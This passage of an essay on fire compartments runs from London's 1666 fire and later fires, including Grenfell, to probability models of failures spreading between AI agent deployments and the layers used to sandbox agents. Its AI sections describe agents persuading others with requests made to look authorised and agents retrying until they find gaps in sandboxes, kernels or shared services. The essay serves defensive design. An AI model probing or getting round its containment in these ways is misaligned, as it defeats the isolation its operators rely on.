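It is less clear how much of the bridge Londoners had rebuilt by 1666. Porter writes that the houses had not been reconstructed, whereas Gerhold writes that the northern part was not fully rebuilt until 1682–83. Heritage Calling (2021), the blog of the public body Historic England, describes some rebuilding, with a gap between the houses. This account best fits the witnesses' reports, because Pepys saw houses on fire at the northern end of the bridge and Harvey describes a block of houses on the bridge coming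 down before the fire stopped. Porter and Heritage Calling both credit the gap with keeping the Great Fire out of Southwark.

The gap held on Sunday, when the gale was at full strength, which makes it better evidence than anything that seemed to stop the fire on Wednesday. But the wind also helped protect Southwark, because it blew from the east, across the bridge, and carried most of the embers up the river or into the City. In 1212 the wind had carried cinders from Southwark over the Thames. A gap of a few houses might not have been enough if the wind in 1666 had blown from the north.

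The gap was an unplanned fire break. Porter explains that the plots stayed empty because landlords and tenants could not agree on who was liable for rebuilding. The same worry about costs had reportedly stopped Bludworth from making a gap around Pudding Lane.

The fire breaks that Londoners did make on Sunday and Monday mostly failed. *The Gazette* reported that people pulled down houses to make "great intervals", but the fire caught the timber and rubbish they left behind and kept spreading. In Cornhill, according to Harvey, the fire crossed the street along wood from houses that people had demolished to stop it.

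Demolition worked better where crews started early or worked quickly. Around the Tower, they pulled houses down before the flames arrived, to protect the gunpowder stored there. *The Gazette* called this "most especially successful" and noted that the Tower was also helped by being upwind. Elsewhere, Harvey credits seamen with teaching the citizens to blow up houses with gunpowder, after the fire had burned for almost three days. Neither source explains why gunpowder did better than hooks and ropes. The most likely reason is speed, since an explosion could bring down a house well before the fire reached it. But the seamen's method became common at about the time the wind dropped, and we can't tell from these accounts how much each helped.

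Some buildings also get credit for stopping the fire. *The Gazette* reports that the flames gradually lost force after meeting brick buildings at the Temple, but it mentions the slackening wind in the same sentence. Harvey writes that the fire was checked at Leadenhall, a large market building, and that the Dutch church in Austin Friars stopped it and survived. Charles II went further in his declaration, which states that brick "in so many places hath resisted and even extinguished the Fire", and that building in stone had turned out badly. He was arguing for a rule that would allow both materials, so he had little reason to disparage stone, but he named no houses. Brick buildings could also burn, and Harvey describes fire getting inside the brick Royal Exchange and running through its galleries.

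These reports probably overstate how much the buildings did to stop the fire. Once the wind fell, the fire was going to stop somewhere, and whatever stood at its edge would seem to have stopped it. Nobody wrote about the brick houses in the middle of the burnt area that had failed to stop it.

The old City wall is a useful check on this because the fire reached it in several places under different conditions. On the northern side, around Cripplegate and Aldersgate, the fire stopped at or near the wall. In the west, with the gale behind it, it burned Ludgate and Newgate, got past the wall, crossed the Fleet ditch and went on up Fleet Street. Most of the 63 acres burnt outside the walls lay in that direction. The wall was much stronger than any party wall, but its gates were openings and embers could fly over the top. These weaknesses existed on every side of the City but mattered far more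 downwind.

### Whether the walls failed

The fire of 1666 is weak evidence against the stone party wall that the Assize described, because most of the houses probably had no such wall. In the taller houses, a wall of the standard height would have stopped well below the roof. Some walls must also have been pierced or thinned, although the evidence for that comes mainly from earlier centuries. No account describes the fire burning through a sound three-foot wall between two houses.

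Complete party walls in every row would not have contained the fire. Embers flew over several houses at a time, the fire crossed Cheapside, and churches with thick stone walls burned from the roof down. Better walls might have slowed the spread along each row and given people more time. Most people spent Sunday moving their furniture, and whether more time would have saved much of the City depends on how they would have used it.

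The best evidence that a compartment could survive such a fire is the City's vaulted cellars. Charles II wrote in his declaration that many people had received "notable benefit" from cellars with strong arches, and he recommended them to anyone building a good house. These cellars had masonry overhead as well as at the sides, so falling embers and burning floors could not easily get in. Almost all the houses above them lacked a barrier on the side the fire came from. The king did not say how many cellars survived or how many failed.

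## Brick party walls after 1666 and compartments in modern buildings

In February 1667, five months after the fire, Parliament required a masonry party wall between every pair of new houses in the City, something London had never had. Large fires then became more common, which suggests that missing walls had not been the main reason fires grew large.

### What the Rebuilding Act required

*An Act for rebuilding the Citty of London*, published by British History Online, gives safety "against future perills of Fire" as one reason for preferring brick. It required all outside walls to be brick or stone, but allowed wood for door and window frames and solid oak for shopfronts. The Act sorted houses into four classes. Houses had two storeys in back lanes, three in more important streets, and four on the main streets, with cellars and garrets in addition. Mansions set back from the street could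 have up to four.

In back lanes, the party wall had to be one and a half bricks thick (about 13 inches) up to the garret and one brick thick within the garret. In the larger streets, it had to be two bricks thick (about 17 inches) on the ground floor and one and a half above. These walls were less than half as thick as the three feet of stone in the medieval rules, but much taller. In a house on a main street, the clear heights of the four storeys added up to 38 feet, and the wall continued above them through the garret. The Act did not require it to rise above the roof.

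Under the medieval rules, a stone wall was built only if at least one neighbour wanted it. After 1666, whoever built first had to build the party wall, half on each plot. His neighbour could not build against it until he had repaid half the cost, with interest at 6 per cent a year.

The City could also appoint sworn surveyors, each with his own district, to see that builders followed the rules. The old viewers had mostly inspected walls on request. A builder convicted of breaking the rules had to give a bond that he would correct or demolish the house, and if he refused he went to jail until he had done so.

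The Act applied only in the City and its Liberties, the districts outside the walls that the City governed, and it did not require anyone to replace an existing timber house. Porter quotes an estimate that the fire burnt a fifth of London's houses. The Act therefore did not require changes to most of the other four-fifths.

### Large fires after the rebuilding

Garrioch counts at least fifty large fires in the two centuries after 1666, or about one every four years. The table lists some of the main ones. Porter describes the two inside the rebuilt City. The others come from an 1861 article in Dickens Journals Online, an archive of the magazines that Charles Dickens edited.

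| Year | Place | Houses burned | Inside the rebuilt City? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1671 | Drury Lane | 60, and the theatre | No | Dickens Journals Online |
| 1676 | Southwark | 600 | No | Dickens Journals Online |
| 1715 | Thames Street | Up to 100, and the Custom House | Yes | Porter |
| 1716 | Nightingale Lane, Wapping | 150 | No | Dickens Journals Online |
| 1748 | Cornhill and Exchange Alley | About 90 | Yes | Porter |
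| 1791 | Rotherhithe | 60, and several vessels | No | Dickens Journals Online |
| 1794 | Wapping | More than 630 | No | Dickens Journals Online |

The largest fires outside the rebuilt City burned about six times as many houses as the largest inside it. This is some evidence, though not strong, that the brick rules limited how far fires could spread. Seven fires are a small part of Garrioch's total, and the districts differed in more than their walls. Wapping and Rotherhithe depended on shipping, and the Wapping fire of 1794 reached an East India warehouse holding 35,000 bags of saltpetre, an ingredient of gunpowder.

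Population growth explains part of the increase in fires. Porter puts London's population at roughly 400,000 in 1650 and 575,000 by 1700, and it kept rising. More households meant more hearths and candles. But London also grew quickly between 1550 and 1633 without a large fire, so growth is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Why brick walls did not end them

Five of the seven fires in the table were outside the area that the 1667 Act covered, so the boundary mattered. Parliament widened it in stages. According to *History of Building Regulations*, Acts of 1707 and 1709 extended control to Westminster, banned timber cornices and required brick parapets to rise two and a half feet above the garret floor. The same guide describes the 1774 Act as covering the whole built-up area, but the rules had spread well before then. The preamble in vLex's *Metropolitan Buildings Act 1772* lists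 existing Acts for Westminster, for the parishes that sent in weekly returns of deaths, and for newer suburbs such as Marylebone and Chelsea. It adds that those Acts had "in many Respects, been found insufficient".

The boundary therefore does little to explain the fires of 1791 and 1794, although many of the houses that burned may have been older than the rules, and it cannot explain the two fires inside the City. The Thames Street fire of 1715 began when a boy making fireworks from his father's gunpowder blew up the house. Porter notes that the quays and riverside sheds there held large stocks of flammable goods, as they had in 1666, which fits Garrioch's argument about trade. The 1748 fire is harder to square with that argument, because it began at a wig-maker's among coffee-houses, which Porter thinks were no great fire risk. It still burned about ninety houses, so it must have got through,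 over or around dozens of party walls.

Fire could pass through a party wall along the floor timbers. The 1667 Act required builders to set main beams at least ten inches into the wall. In a 13-inch party wall, that could leave as little as three inches of brick between the end of a beam and the house next door. Two beams entering from opposite sides could not fit end to end, so they would have had to lie side by side inside the wall.

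The 1772 Act barred main beams from going more than nine inches into a party wall. Beams from neighbouring houses could not meet or lie opposite each other, and had to be at least nine inches apart. The Act also required hard, well-burnt bricks and made party walls rise eighteen inches above the roof or gutter. Parliament would have had little reason to set such detailed rules if builders were already doing all this, so soft bricks, touching beams and walls that ended at the roof were probably common, although the Act is only indirect evidence of that.

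Speed and short leases may have lowered the quality of the work. Most of the new houses were up by 1672. Porter writes that builders typically held leases of no more than sixty years, and that not all the houses were well built as a result. It is harder to judge how strictly the surveyors enforced the rules, though Porter says they did stop people from building tenements in the back courts.

The king had wanted to remove the City's old alleys and courts, but people needed cheap housing, and landlords rebuilt most of them behind the brick fronts. The architect Nicholas Hawksmoor complained of "Dirty Rotten Sheds, allways Tumbling or takeing fire". He was disappointed that London had not become a grander city and was probably exaggerating, but Garrioch cites a fire of 1768 in St Bartholomew's Close in which wooden outbuildings played a part. Fire could spread along a row of sheds that ran past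 the end of a party wall.

The water supply also remained fragile. The water engine at London Bridge had burned early in the Great Fire, but the 1667 Act made an exception that let its owner rebuild the engine house in timber. Fire destroyed the London Bridge waterworks again in 1779. In 1797 the Shadwell waterworks, which could pump nearly a thousand gallons a minute to its customers, burned down in an hour and a half for lack of water.

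### Stronger rules and better firefighting

Parliament replaced the 1772 Act with the *Fire Prevention (Metropolis) Act 1774* (vLex), which divided all buildings into seven classes. For the first time, the most dangerous trades had to have the thickest walls. Breweries, sugar refineries, foundries, soap works and turpentine distilleries went into the top class whatever their size, as did most warehouses that had more than three storeys or were at least 31 feet high. Above the ground floor, a new party wall in this class had to be two bricks thick up to the rooms in the roof of the taller of the two buildings, and one and a half bricks thick from there to the top. The 1667 Act had allowed walls half a brick thinner at both levels.

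Firefighting improved over the same period. Londoners had no fire insurance in 1666. Insurance companies later ran fire brigades, and Garrioch cites a history of these that starts in 1680. By the 1770s, other Acts provided for fire engines, water at fires and rewards for people who helped. According to the article in Dickens Journals Online, by 1861 the police had authority to pull down houses in a fire's path and often used it.

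The last fire in the table is the one at Wapping in 1794. Another in the same district in 1800 burned thirty houses as well as warehouses, but the later London fires in the 1861 article were mostly in single large buildings, such as theatres and a brewery. Fires that burned whole streets of houses therefore seem to have become rare by about 1800. This date is rough because the article is not a full list and Garrioch's count continues into the 1860s. The change came a generation after the 1774 Act, about long enough for new walls to replace many old ones. But it also came after a century of better pumps and paid firemen, so we cannot tell from the timing how much the walls contributed.

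### Tooley Street and the open doors

The danger had meanwhile shifted to warehouses. An Act of Parliament from the 1840s limited each undivided space in a London warehouse to 200,000 cubic feet, roughly a cube with sides of 58 feet. A warehouse could be much larger if solid walls divided it. *The Great Fire at London Bridge*, an article in the magazine *Once a Week* from July 1861, describes how some textile wholesalers avoided the limit by arguing that their buildings were not mere warehouses, because they opened their bales on the premises. One of these buildings, beside St Paul's, had 1,100,000 cubic feet and no partition walls.

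In warehouses that did have the walls, porters still had to move goods from one part to the next, so the walls had iron doors that someone had to shut.

On 22 June 1861 a fire started at Cotton's Wharf, off Tooley Street on the south bank of the Thames, probably when stored goods ignited by themselves. The wharf had eight or nine six-storey warehouses, according to a contemporary newspaper report held by the National Library of New Zealand. Tea and silk were stored on the upper floors, with tallow, tar, oil and cotton below. London Fire Brigade's *The Tooley Street fire* attributes the rapid spread to iron fire doors left open between the storage rooms. James Braidwood, who led the insurers' joint fire brigade, had recommended keeping the doors closed. He died that evening when the front of a warehouse fell on him. According to Marshall's *The River Seemed Almost Turned to Blood*, the fire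 burned for more than two weeks, covered three acres and killed at least six men. It destroyed at least £2 million of goods and property.

The Fire Brigade's account suggests that the fire might have burned itself out if the doors had been closed. Two weeks after the fire began, *Once a Week* also blamed the doors, warning that such buildings were "no stronger than the vigilance of the warehousemen" who had to shut the doors. Open doors very probably let the fire spread faster, but it is less certain that closed doors would have contained it. Firefighters had no water for nearly an hour, partly because the tide was low, and the heat could also damage the walls. *Once a Week* explained that iron girders expand as they get hot and can push out even strong walls. It reported that one of the buildings destroyed had been rebuilt as "fire-proof" after an earlier fire.

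Even so, the newspaper reported that the warehouses' bare walls were still standing after everything else had gone, much like those of the stone churches in 1666. Luck also helped limit the damage. The wind had dropped completely, and the fire stopped just short of cellars holding huge quantities of turpentine.

### Hidden voids at Windsor and a shared surface at Grenfell

The 1992 fire at Windsor Castle travelled through spaces that were not meant to be routes. Old buildings often have voids behind panelling, beneath floors and above ceilings because of how they were built. Jackman and Passey write that the fire kept breaking out ahead of the firefighters as it spread through unsealed voids. They repeat a remark that explosives might have worked as well as water, which is close to what seamen taught Londoners in 1666. Jackman and Passey strongly support compartments, so their example of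 a failure deserves some trust.

They also describe ways a barrier can fail while it is still in place. A door may warp in the heat and open a gap around its edge long before it burns through. Pipes can conduct heat through a sealed wall. A thin barrier in a roof may stop flames but let through enough radiant heat to ignite timber on the other side. A barrier in the roof is also useless if it does not line up with the wall below it.

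In June 2017 an electrical fault in a fridge-freezer started a fire in flat 16 of Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats, according to Legal Action Group's summary of the inquiry's findings, *Grenfell Tower Inquiry phase 1 report published*. The fire killed 72 people. Each flat was meant to be a compartment that would contain a kitchen fire, but a refurbishment had covered the outside of the tower with aluminium panels that had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that melts and burns.

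The chair of the public inquiry, Sir Martin Moore-Bick, called these panels "the principal reason why the flames spread so rapidly up the building", in a statement quoted in Inside Housing's *Grenfell Inquiry ACM cladding was primary cause of fire spread*. The flames climbed about four metres a minute, more than a storey, but this was slow for this kind of cladding. In a similar fire in Dubai, flames had climbed 22 metres a minute.

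pinfa's *Grenfell Inquiry Phase 1 conclusions*, a summary by a trade body for makers of flame retardants, describes how the fire got out of one flat and into others. The materials around the new windows made it unusually likely that a kitchen fire would reach the cladding. Windows and ventilation units on other floors then failed and let the fire back in. Some fire doors inside the tower also failed. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 1 Report* has a chapter on the loss of compartmentation and, according to Inside Housing, concluded that the failure was total.

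The Grenfell fire was both a spreading failure and a common-cause failure. It spread between flats through the combustible cladding, and it could enter so many of them because they all had the same weak point next to that cladding. Like the retailer's document store, the cladding touched every compartment and had been added for reasons unrelated to containment. Checking the walls between the flats would not have revealed the danger, because the refurbishment had changed the outside of the building.

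### Fires that stay small

Insurance premiums are a better guide than famous disasters to how often compartments fail, because insurers have to price the warehouses that never burn as well as those that do. *Once a Week* reports that after fires destroyed several large cotton warehouses in Liverpool in one year, premiums there rose from eight shillings to thirty-five for every £100 insured. An Act of 1841 then banned continuous roofs and wooden doors, required party walls between buildings and limited the size of each warehouse. Premiums then returned to normal. Insuring £10,000 of cotton would have cost £175 a year at the higher rate and £40 at the lower one.

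The insurers had their own money at stake, so their premiums are better evidence than praise from an architect or a lawmaker. But premiums that jump after a bad year often fall again anyway. The Act also changed roofs, doors and building sizes, so we cannot attribute the whole drop to the walls.

Compartments in blocks of flats usually seem to hold. The Grenfell inquiry considered a kitchen fire as large as the one in flat 16 "almost certain" to happen at some point in the life of a block, yet very few of Britain's thousands of blocks have burned like Grenfell. This argument is rough because it leaves out fires that damaged two or three flats without making the national news.

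People also come to rely on compartments that usually hold. London's fire service advised residents of tower blocks to stay in their flats during a fire elsewhere in the building, because it assumed the fire would not spread beyond the flat where it began. If the fire is contained, staying put is safer than walking down a smoky staircase. At Grenfell the fire did spread, and the inquiry found that the fire service had relied on the advice too heavily.

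## What probability theory says about walls that fail together

A company that relies on sandboxes assumes that one failure will rarely come with others, much like the advice to stay put during a fire in a tower block. A few simple models show how much this depends on what the deployments share. The probabilities below are illustrative, so the results matter less than how much they change when one assumption changes.

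### Ten deployments and one shared cause

Suppose a company runs ten deployments, and each has a 1% chance of failing in a given month. If the failures are independent, the chance that two particular deployments both fail that month is 1% of 1%, or one in 10,000. The chance that all ten fail is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, which is too small to matter in practice.

Now suppose a tenth of each deployment's failures come from a cause that hits all ten at once, such as a bad update to the model they share. Each deployment still has a 1% chance of failing in a given month, 0.9% from independent causes and 0.1% from the shared one. But the chance of losing all ten together is now about 0.1% a month, or roughly once in 83 years, which is 10¹⁷ times as likely as before.

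Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Beta is the share of a component's failures that come from a shared cause, here 10%. Rausand and Lundteigen, in their lecture slides *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, describe the model as perhaps the most common approach across industries. They explain that engineers can choose beta using a checklist in the international safety standard IEC 61508, which has 37 questions about matters such as separation, diversity and training. The answers give a beta of 0.5% to 5% for the electronics that make decisions, and 1% to 10% for sensors and for equipment such as valves. An older checklist goes up to 30% for the worst designs.

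Those ranges are for industrial equipment. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026) adds that larger values arise when components share their environment, design or maintenance. Ten copies of one language model share nearly all their design, so 10% may well be too low for them.

The shared cause does not change the average loss, which is 0.1 deployments a month in both cases, but it concentrates the losses in fewer, worse months. At least one deployment fails in 9.6% of months when failures are independent, compared with 8.7% when a tenth of failures are shared. A company with a beta of 10% has an 89% chance of going ten years without losing all its deployments at once, so it could learn very little about that risk from ten years without such a loss.

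Adding deployments doesn't help either. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) proves this for groups of AI agents that share a model. The paper uses the average loss in the worst months, because that is when a financial system is in danger. With the numbers above, the average loss in the worst 1% of months never falls below about 11% of all deployments, however many the company runs. If failures were independent, it would shrink towards 1% as the number of deployments grew.

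### How many fail at once

The beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause makes every component fail. Rausand and Lundteigen note that in practice a shared cause often makes only some components fail, so the model can be too pessimistic. The binomial failure rate model instead assumes that shocks arrive at random and that each component has a fixed probability of failing in a shock.

The choice between these two models greatly changes the average size of a failure, even when they agree about every pair of components. Lagos and Ávila compared several models of 30 components, each set so that when one component fails, any other given component has a one-in-five chance of failing with it. The average failure event took out 1.24 components in the beta-factor model and 6 in the binomial model.

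The two versions differ even more in how many components fail together than in their averages. The formulas imply that in the beta-factor version, about one event in 121 destroys all thirty components and every other event destroys just one. In the binomial version, events routinely destroy half a dozen components but practically never all thirty. Researchers have measured how often pairs of AI models make the same mistake, but we cannot determine from those measurements which version applies.

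Engineers have the same difficulty with ordinary machinery. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) explains that they generally know a lot about how often a component fails but very little about how many others fail with it. Joint failures are rare, so engineers have few examples even from a large plant.

The company could split its ten deployments between two different models. If the models have no causes of failure in common, losing all ten deployments takes two separate 0.1% events in the same month, a chance of one in a million. But developers train their models on overlapping data. If a tenth of the causes that bring down one model also bring down the other, the chance of losing all ten is 0.01%, which is a hundred times higher than one in a million but ten times lower than with a single model. Splitting the deployments also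 nearly doubles the chance of losing at least five together, to 0.2%, because there are now two models that can fail.

None of these figures depends on the walls between deployments.

### Failures that pass from neighbour to neighbour

When failures can spread, the quality of the walls matters a great deal. Suppose a large system links every deployment to four others, and each link has a wall that lets a failure through with probability q. If one deployment fails, how many will the company lose in total, on average?

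The first failure can reach four neighbours, so it causes 4q new ones on average. Each of those has one neighbour that has already failed and three that have not, so it causes 3q more. The next round is 3q times as large again, and so on:

1 + 4q + 4q × 3q + 4q × (3q)² + … = 1 + 4q/(1 − 3q)

| Chance that a wall fails (q) | New failures per old one (3q) | Expected number lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 1.2 |
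| 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 13 |
| 0.32 | 0.96 | 33 |
| One third or more | 1 or more | No finite limit |

Once q reaches one third, each failure causes at least one more on average, and the sum grows without limit. A real system has a finite number of deployments, but failures can now spread to a large share of them.

Walls that look nearly the same can therefore perform very differently. Lowering q from 0.1 to 0.05 makes little difference, because most failures already stayed where they started. Lowering it from 0.3 to 0.2 saves ten deployments for every failure that starts. Neglect that raises q from 0.3 to 0.32 more than doubles the loss. London's owners cut beams and cupboards into their party walls one at a time, and they could have come close to such a threshold without noticing much change in ordinary fires.

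The formula is a special case of one that Newman derived for diseases in *The spread of epidemic disease on networks*. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of threshold for AI agents in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*. They multiply the number of agents each agent can reach by the chance that an agent it reaches adopts its unsafe plan. If the product is below one, the chain of failures stays finite.

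The calculation leaves out loops. In Newman's networks, two branches of an outbreak almost never meet again, but in a street your neighbour's neighbour is often your neighbour too. On a square grid where each house shares a wall with four neighbours, some leaks only lead back to houses that are already burning, so the threshold is one half instead of one third. Physicists call this the percolation threshold. Below it, the leaky walls connect only small clusters of houses, while above it one cluster stretches across the whole city.

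### One bad day in a hundred

Walls don't perform equally well every day. Suppose q is 0.1 on 99 days and 0.4 on the hundredth. On the hundredth day, each failure causes an average of 1.2 new ones, so the losses can keep growing. Using the average q of 0.103 hides this risk, because the formula then gives an expected loss of only 1.6 deployments per starting failure.

At q = 0.4, about 46% of starting failures still die out because the first few walls happen to hold. The other 54% keep spreading, and in a large random network each reaches about 54% of all deployments. A company with 1,000 deployments therefore has a 54% chance of losing around 540, or an expected loss of roughly 290. If one failure starts every day, the company loses an average of about 4.5 deployments a day over the hundred days, nearly three times the figure calculated from the average q. The single bad day accounts for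 about two-thirds of the total loss.

Newman is right that independent variation between individual links "makes no difference whatsoever", because the good and bad walls average out along any path. This averaging fails when all the walls are bad at the same time, as they were when Londoners faced a drought and a gale together.

In an intermediate case, each deployment's walls are either all good or all bad. Kenah and Robins, in *Second look at the spread of epidemics on networks*, found that Newman's method still gives the right threshold and final size in this case, but can give the wrong chance of a runaway loss. For example, if 40% of deployments leak to all four neighbours when they fail and the rest leak to none, the average q is still 0.4. Only 22% of starting failures run away, instead of 54%, but those that do are just as large.

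Bad days are probably worse than a change in q alone would make them. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, a stressful event makes agents capable of more harm and weakens the controls around them at the same time. For instance, reviewers fall behind when there is most to review. Such an event would probably also start more failures.

### A shared service makes everyone a neighbour

So far each deployment has had four neighbours, but a shared document store can give it many more. If 1,000 deployments read and write the same store, each one has 999 neighbours, even if nobody linked them directly.

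A very good wall might have only a 0.2% chance of letting a failure through on each link. If each deployment had four neighbours, a failure would almost never spread, and the expected number of deployments lost, including the first, would be 1.01. With 999 neighbours, each failure causes about two new ones (999 × 0.002). One starting failure then has about an 80% chance of spreading widely, and if it does, it reaches about 80% of the deployments. With a 1% monthly failure rate, ten of the 1,000 deployments would fail on their own in a typical month, and the chance that none of those ten failures spreads widely is about one in eight million.

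Splitting the service greatly reduces the expected loss, even with the same walls. If the company runs ten separate copies of the store, each for 100 deployments, a failed deployment has 99 neighbours and causes an average of 0.2 new failures. The expected loss then falls to about 1.25 deployments.

Even a few heavily connected deployments can sharply lower the threshold. Suppose 99% of deployments have four neighbours and 1% have a hundred. The average number of neighbours rises only from four to about five, but the threshold from Newman's formula falls from 33% to 4.5%. It falls so far because about one link in five leads to one of these hubs, and a failure that reaches a hub can spread along 99 other links. *Statistical physics of vaccination* (2016) describes the extreme case, in which the number of links varies so widely that the threshold tends to zero in very large networks, and even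 a tiny leak per link is enough for a large outbreak.

This calculation treats each of the 999 links as a separate chance, which is reasonable for a false note that other agents may or may not read and believe, but wrong for a package server that installs the same faulty file everywhere. If a failure has a 0.2% chance of corrupting the server, and a corrupted server brings down all 1,000 deployments, then on average 499 failures in 500 do no further damage and one destroys everything. The average number of new failures is still about two. Xing and Lin (2025), in *Looking Forward*, think failures are more likely to travel up from basic layers such as system software to the agents than down, because the upper layers depend on the lower ones. If so, some shared services will fail more like houses in a drought, with many damaged at once, than like a row of houses where damage spreads from neighbour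 to neighbour.

### Fire breaks for the expected spark

An owner with a limited number of walls will want to put them where trouble usually starts. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle studied systems designed this way. Their example is a forest on a 32 by 32 grid, where each cell holds a tree or is empty. A spark that lands on a tree burns it and every tree connected to it. The aim is to have as many trees as possible left after a spark.

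With random planting, the best result on a large grid comes near the percolation threshold, where about 59% of cells have trees. Beyond that, one spark can burn most of the forest. Carlson and Doyle instead planted trees one at a time, always in the cell that gave the best expected result. Their program took into account where sparks were likely, which was mostly towards one corner. It left lines of empty cells as fire breaks, and more than 90% of the grid still had trees after an average spark. The fire breaks enclosed small compartments where sparks were common and large ones where they were rare.

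A company might make the same choice. Suppose it has 80 deployments, 40 that read emails from customers and 40 that work on internal files, and can build at most ten compartments. A failure destroys the whole compartment where it starts, and 95% of failures start on the email side. The best plan is eight compartments of five on the email side and two of twenty on the internal side. The expected loss is 5.75 deployments per failure, compared with 8 for ten equal compartments.

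If failures then become equally common on both sides, the clever plan loses an average of 12.5 deployments per failure, while equal compartments still lose 8. If 95% of failures start on the internal side, the clever plan loses more than 19. London's medieval rules had a similar weakness once merchants filled the riverside with pitch and oil.

Carlson and Doyle describe such systems as having "highly optimized tolerance", meaning that they tolerate the hazards the designer expected. Their forest also depended on every part of each fire break, because one tree in the wrong cell let fire through to the next compartment. In a randomly planted forest, one extra tree made no real difference. They suggest accepting a slightly lower yield in return for spare protection.

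Long quiet periods make that advice harder to follow. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* explains that when fires are rare, it is better on average to put firebreaks further apart, even though each fire then burns more trees. The same reasoning would lead a company to remove some of its walls after a year with few failures.

The forest model can help us think about walls, but it should not be used to set their number. Carlson and Doyle themselves say that it does not realistically represent any system. In a very large forest, lines of empty cells take up almost no land, so the best design can have nearly all the trees and only tiny fires. *Highly optimized tolerance and power laws in dense and sparse resource regimes* discusses this flaw. The loss from walls between agents doesn't become negligible in this way, because each wall blocks some useful work. The forest also has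 a single planner. *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (2011) replaces the planner with many owners who each look after their own interests, which is closer to how Londoners decided on party walls.

### What the remedies do on a bad day

We can test the main remedies on the bad day described above, when q is 0.4 and each deployment has four neighbours.

| Remedy | New failures per old one | Expected number lost |
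|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | No finite limit |
| Cut one of every deployment's four links | 0.8 | 7 |
| Use two models at random, if failures cannot pass between them | 0.6 | 3 |
| Stop each failure in half the time | 0.68 | 3.8 |

Any one of these is enough to bring the system back below the threshold. Stopping failures in half the time reduces q by slightly less than half. A 40% chance of a leak over a full day corresponds to 22.5% for each half-day, because a failure stays contained for the day only if it doesn't leak in either half.

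The figure for two models is the most optimistic in the table. It might be about right for an attack that exploits a quirk of one model. But a false refund policy in plain English could mislead both models equally, and then q would stay at 0.4.

Nagaraj and Lee describe another way for different models to fail together. In their mathematical model, agents copy part of what the others do. If agents pass on half of their peers' average behaviour, the group's losses double. If agents rely on each other more under pressure, losses rise and fall together across the whole group, even when the agents share no model, prompt or tool. The mathematics is sound, but Nagaraj and Lee call the extra reliance under pressure a conjecture, and no experiment has tested it.

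### Agents that try again and people who respond

An agent trying to finish its task might look for a gap in a wall, as might an attacker, whereas a fire does not. Suppose a wall stops nine attempts in ten. After four attempts, the chance that at least one has succeeded is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. With four neighbours, this is just above the threshold of one third, so a wall that held losses to 1.6 deployments against a single attempt no longer limits them. This calculation assumes the attempts are independent. An agent that learns from its mistakes would succeed more often, while a wall with no gap would stop every attempt.

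Failures can also spread between agents through more than one kind of link. Nagaraj and Lee distinguish technical links, such as a shared password, from persuasion, where one agent asks another to do something harmful and makes the request look authorised. If each failure causes 0.6 new ones through technical links and 0.7 through persuasion, the deployments would look safe in a test of either one alone. But the two add up to 1.3 new failures, and a runaway failure would reach about 42% of the deployments.

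If a failure would otherwise reach 80% of a company's deployments, walls that divide them into ten isolated groups cap the loss at 8%, even with as many links inside each group as before. But Nagaraj and Lee point out that the cap applies to each starting point. An attacker who gets into all ten groups can still reach the full 80%, and so could a bad model update that starts a failure in every group at once.

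The models in this section also leave out people who notice the failure and act. As *The structure and function of complex networks* explains, the percolation formulas give the final size of a loss but not how fast it grows, and whether anyone can help depends on that speed. Suppose the number of failed deployments would grow by a fifth every hour without intervention, and staff can shut down 20 an hour. If 80 have failed, 16 more fail in the next hour and the total falls, but if 120 have failed, 24 more fail and the total rises despite the shutdowns.

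The tipping point is 100 failures, beyond which the staff can no longer catch up. If they spend two hours at 80 failures working out what has gone wrong, they will face 115 by the time they start responding. For the Great Fire, a later judgement put the tipping point at fifteen or sixteen houses.

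## How AI agents are separated in practice and what operators report

The wall around a real AI agent consists of several layers of software, each of which stops something different. Probability models represent the whole wall by a single number, the chance that it lets a failure through. Operators seldom publish enough to estimate that number, but a few have described how they build the layers and what went wrong with them.

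### Seven layers, from the inside out

The innermost layer separates what each agent reads. A model's context is the text it is working from at a given moment, and its memory is what the harness saves and gives back later. If the retailer starts a fresh context for each customer, the customer service agent cannot repeat to one customer what another wrote. Telling an agent to keep information private is much less reliable. Reid and colleagues cite tests in which agents summarising meetings leaked private information about 40% of the time, despite prompts telling them to protect it. A fresh context does not keep out false statements in the customer's email, the order or the refund policy, because the agent must still read them. Separate contexts also achieve little if every agent loads the same saved notes.

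Keeping contexts apart may also help agents check each other's work. Waites, in *Artificial organisations*, describes a system in which one agent drafts a document, a second checks it against the sources, and a third judges the argument without seeing the sources. Over 474 tasks, the second agent found made-up material in 52% of the drafts it received. We don't yet know how much of the benefit came from the separation and how much from having a checker, and Waites presents the result as a reason to run a controlled experiment.

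The next layer is the process sandbox, a set of rules in the operating system that restricts one running program. It could let the retailer's coding agent change files only in the web shop's folder. The agent has to edit the code there to be useful, so it can still ruin the web shop. Every program on the computer also shares one kernel, the core of the operating system, and a flaw in it could let the agent get around the rules.

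A container gives a program its own view of files, running programs and network connections. An agent inside one doesn't see another agent's files, and the operator can delete the container after each task, along with any damage inside it. The container still needs a way for files to enter and results to leave. Containers on one machine normally share its kernel, just as sandboxed programs do.

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, so an agent that takes over that kernel has still not reached the real computer's kernel. The agent needs a shared folder or a connection to the outside to do useful work. Virtual machines on the same computer share its hardware and the hypervisor, the software that runs them.

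Limits on outgoing network traffic are usually lists of permitted destinations, with everything else blocked. This stops the accounts agent from sending the ledger to an unlisted destination. But the accounts agent must be able to reach the bank, and the coding agent must be able to reach the server that supplies software packages. Agents that use the same package server all depend on it, however well their separate environments are isolated.

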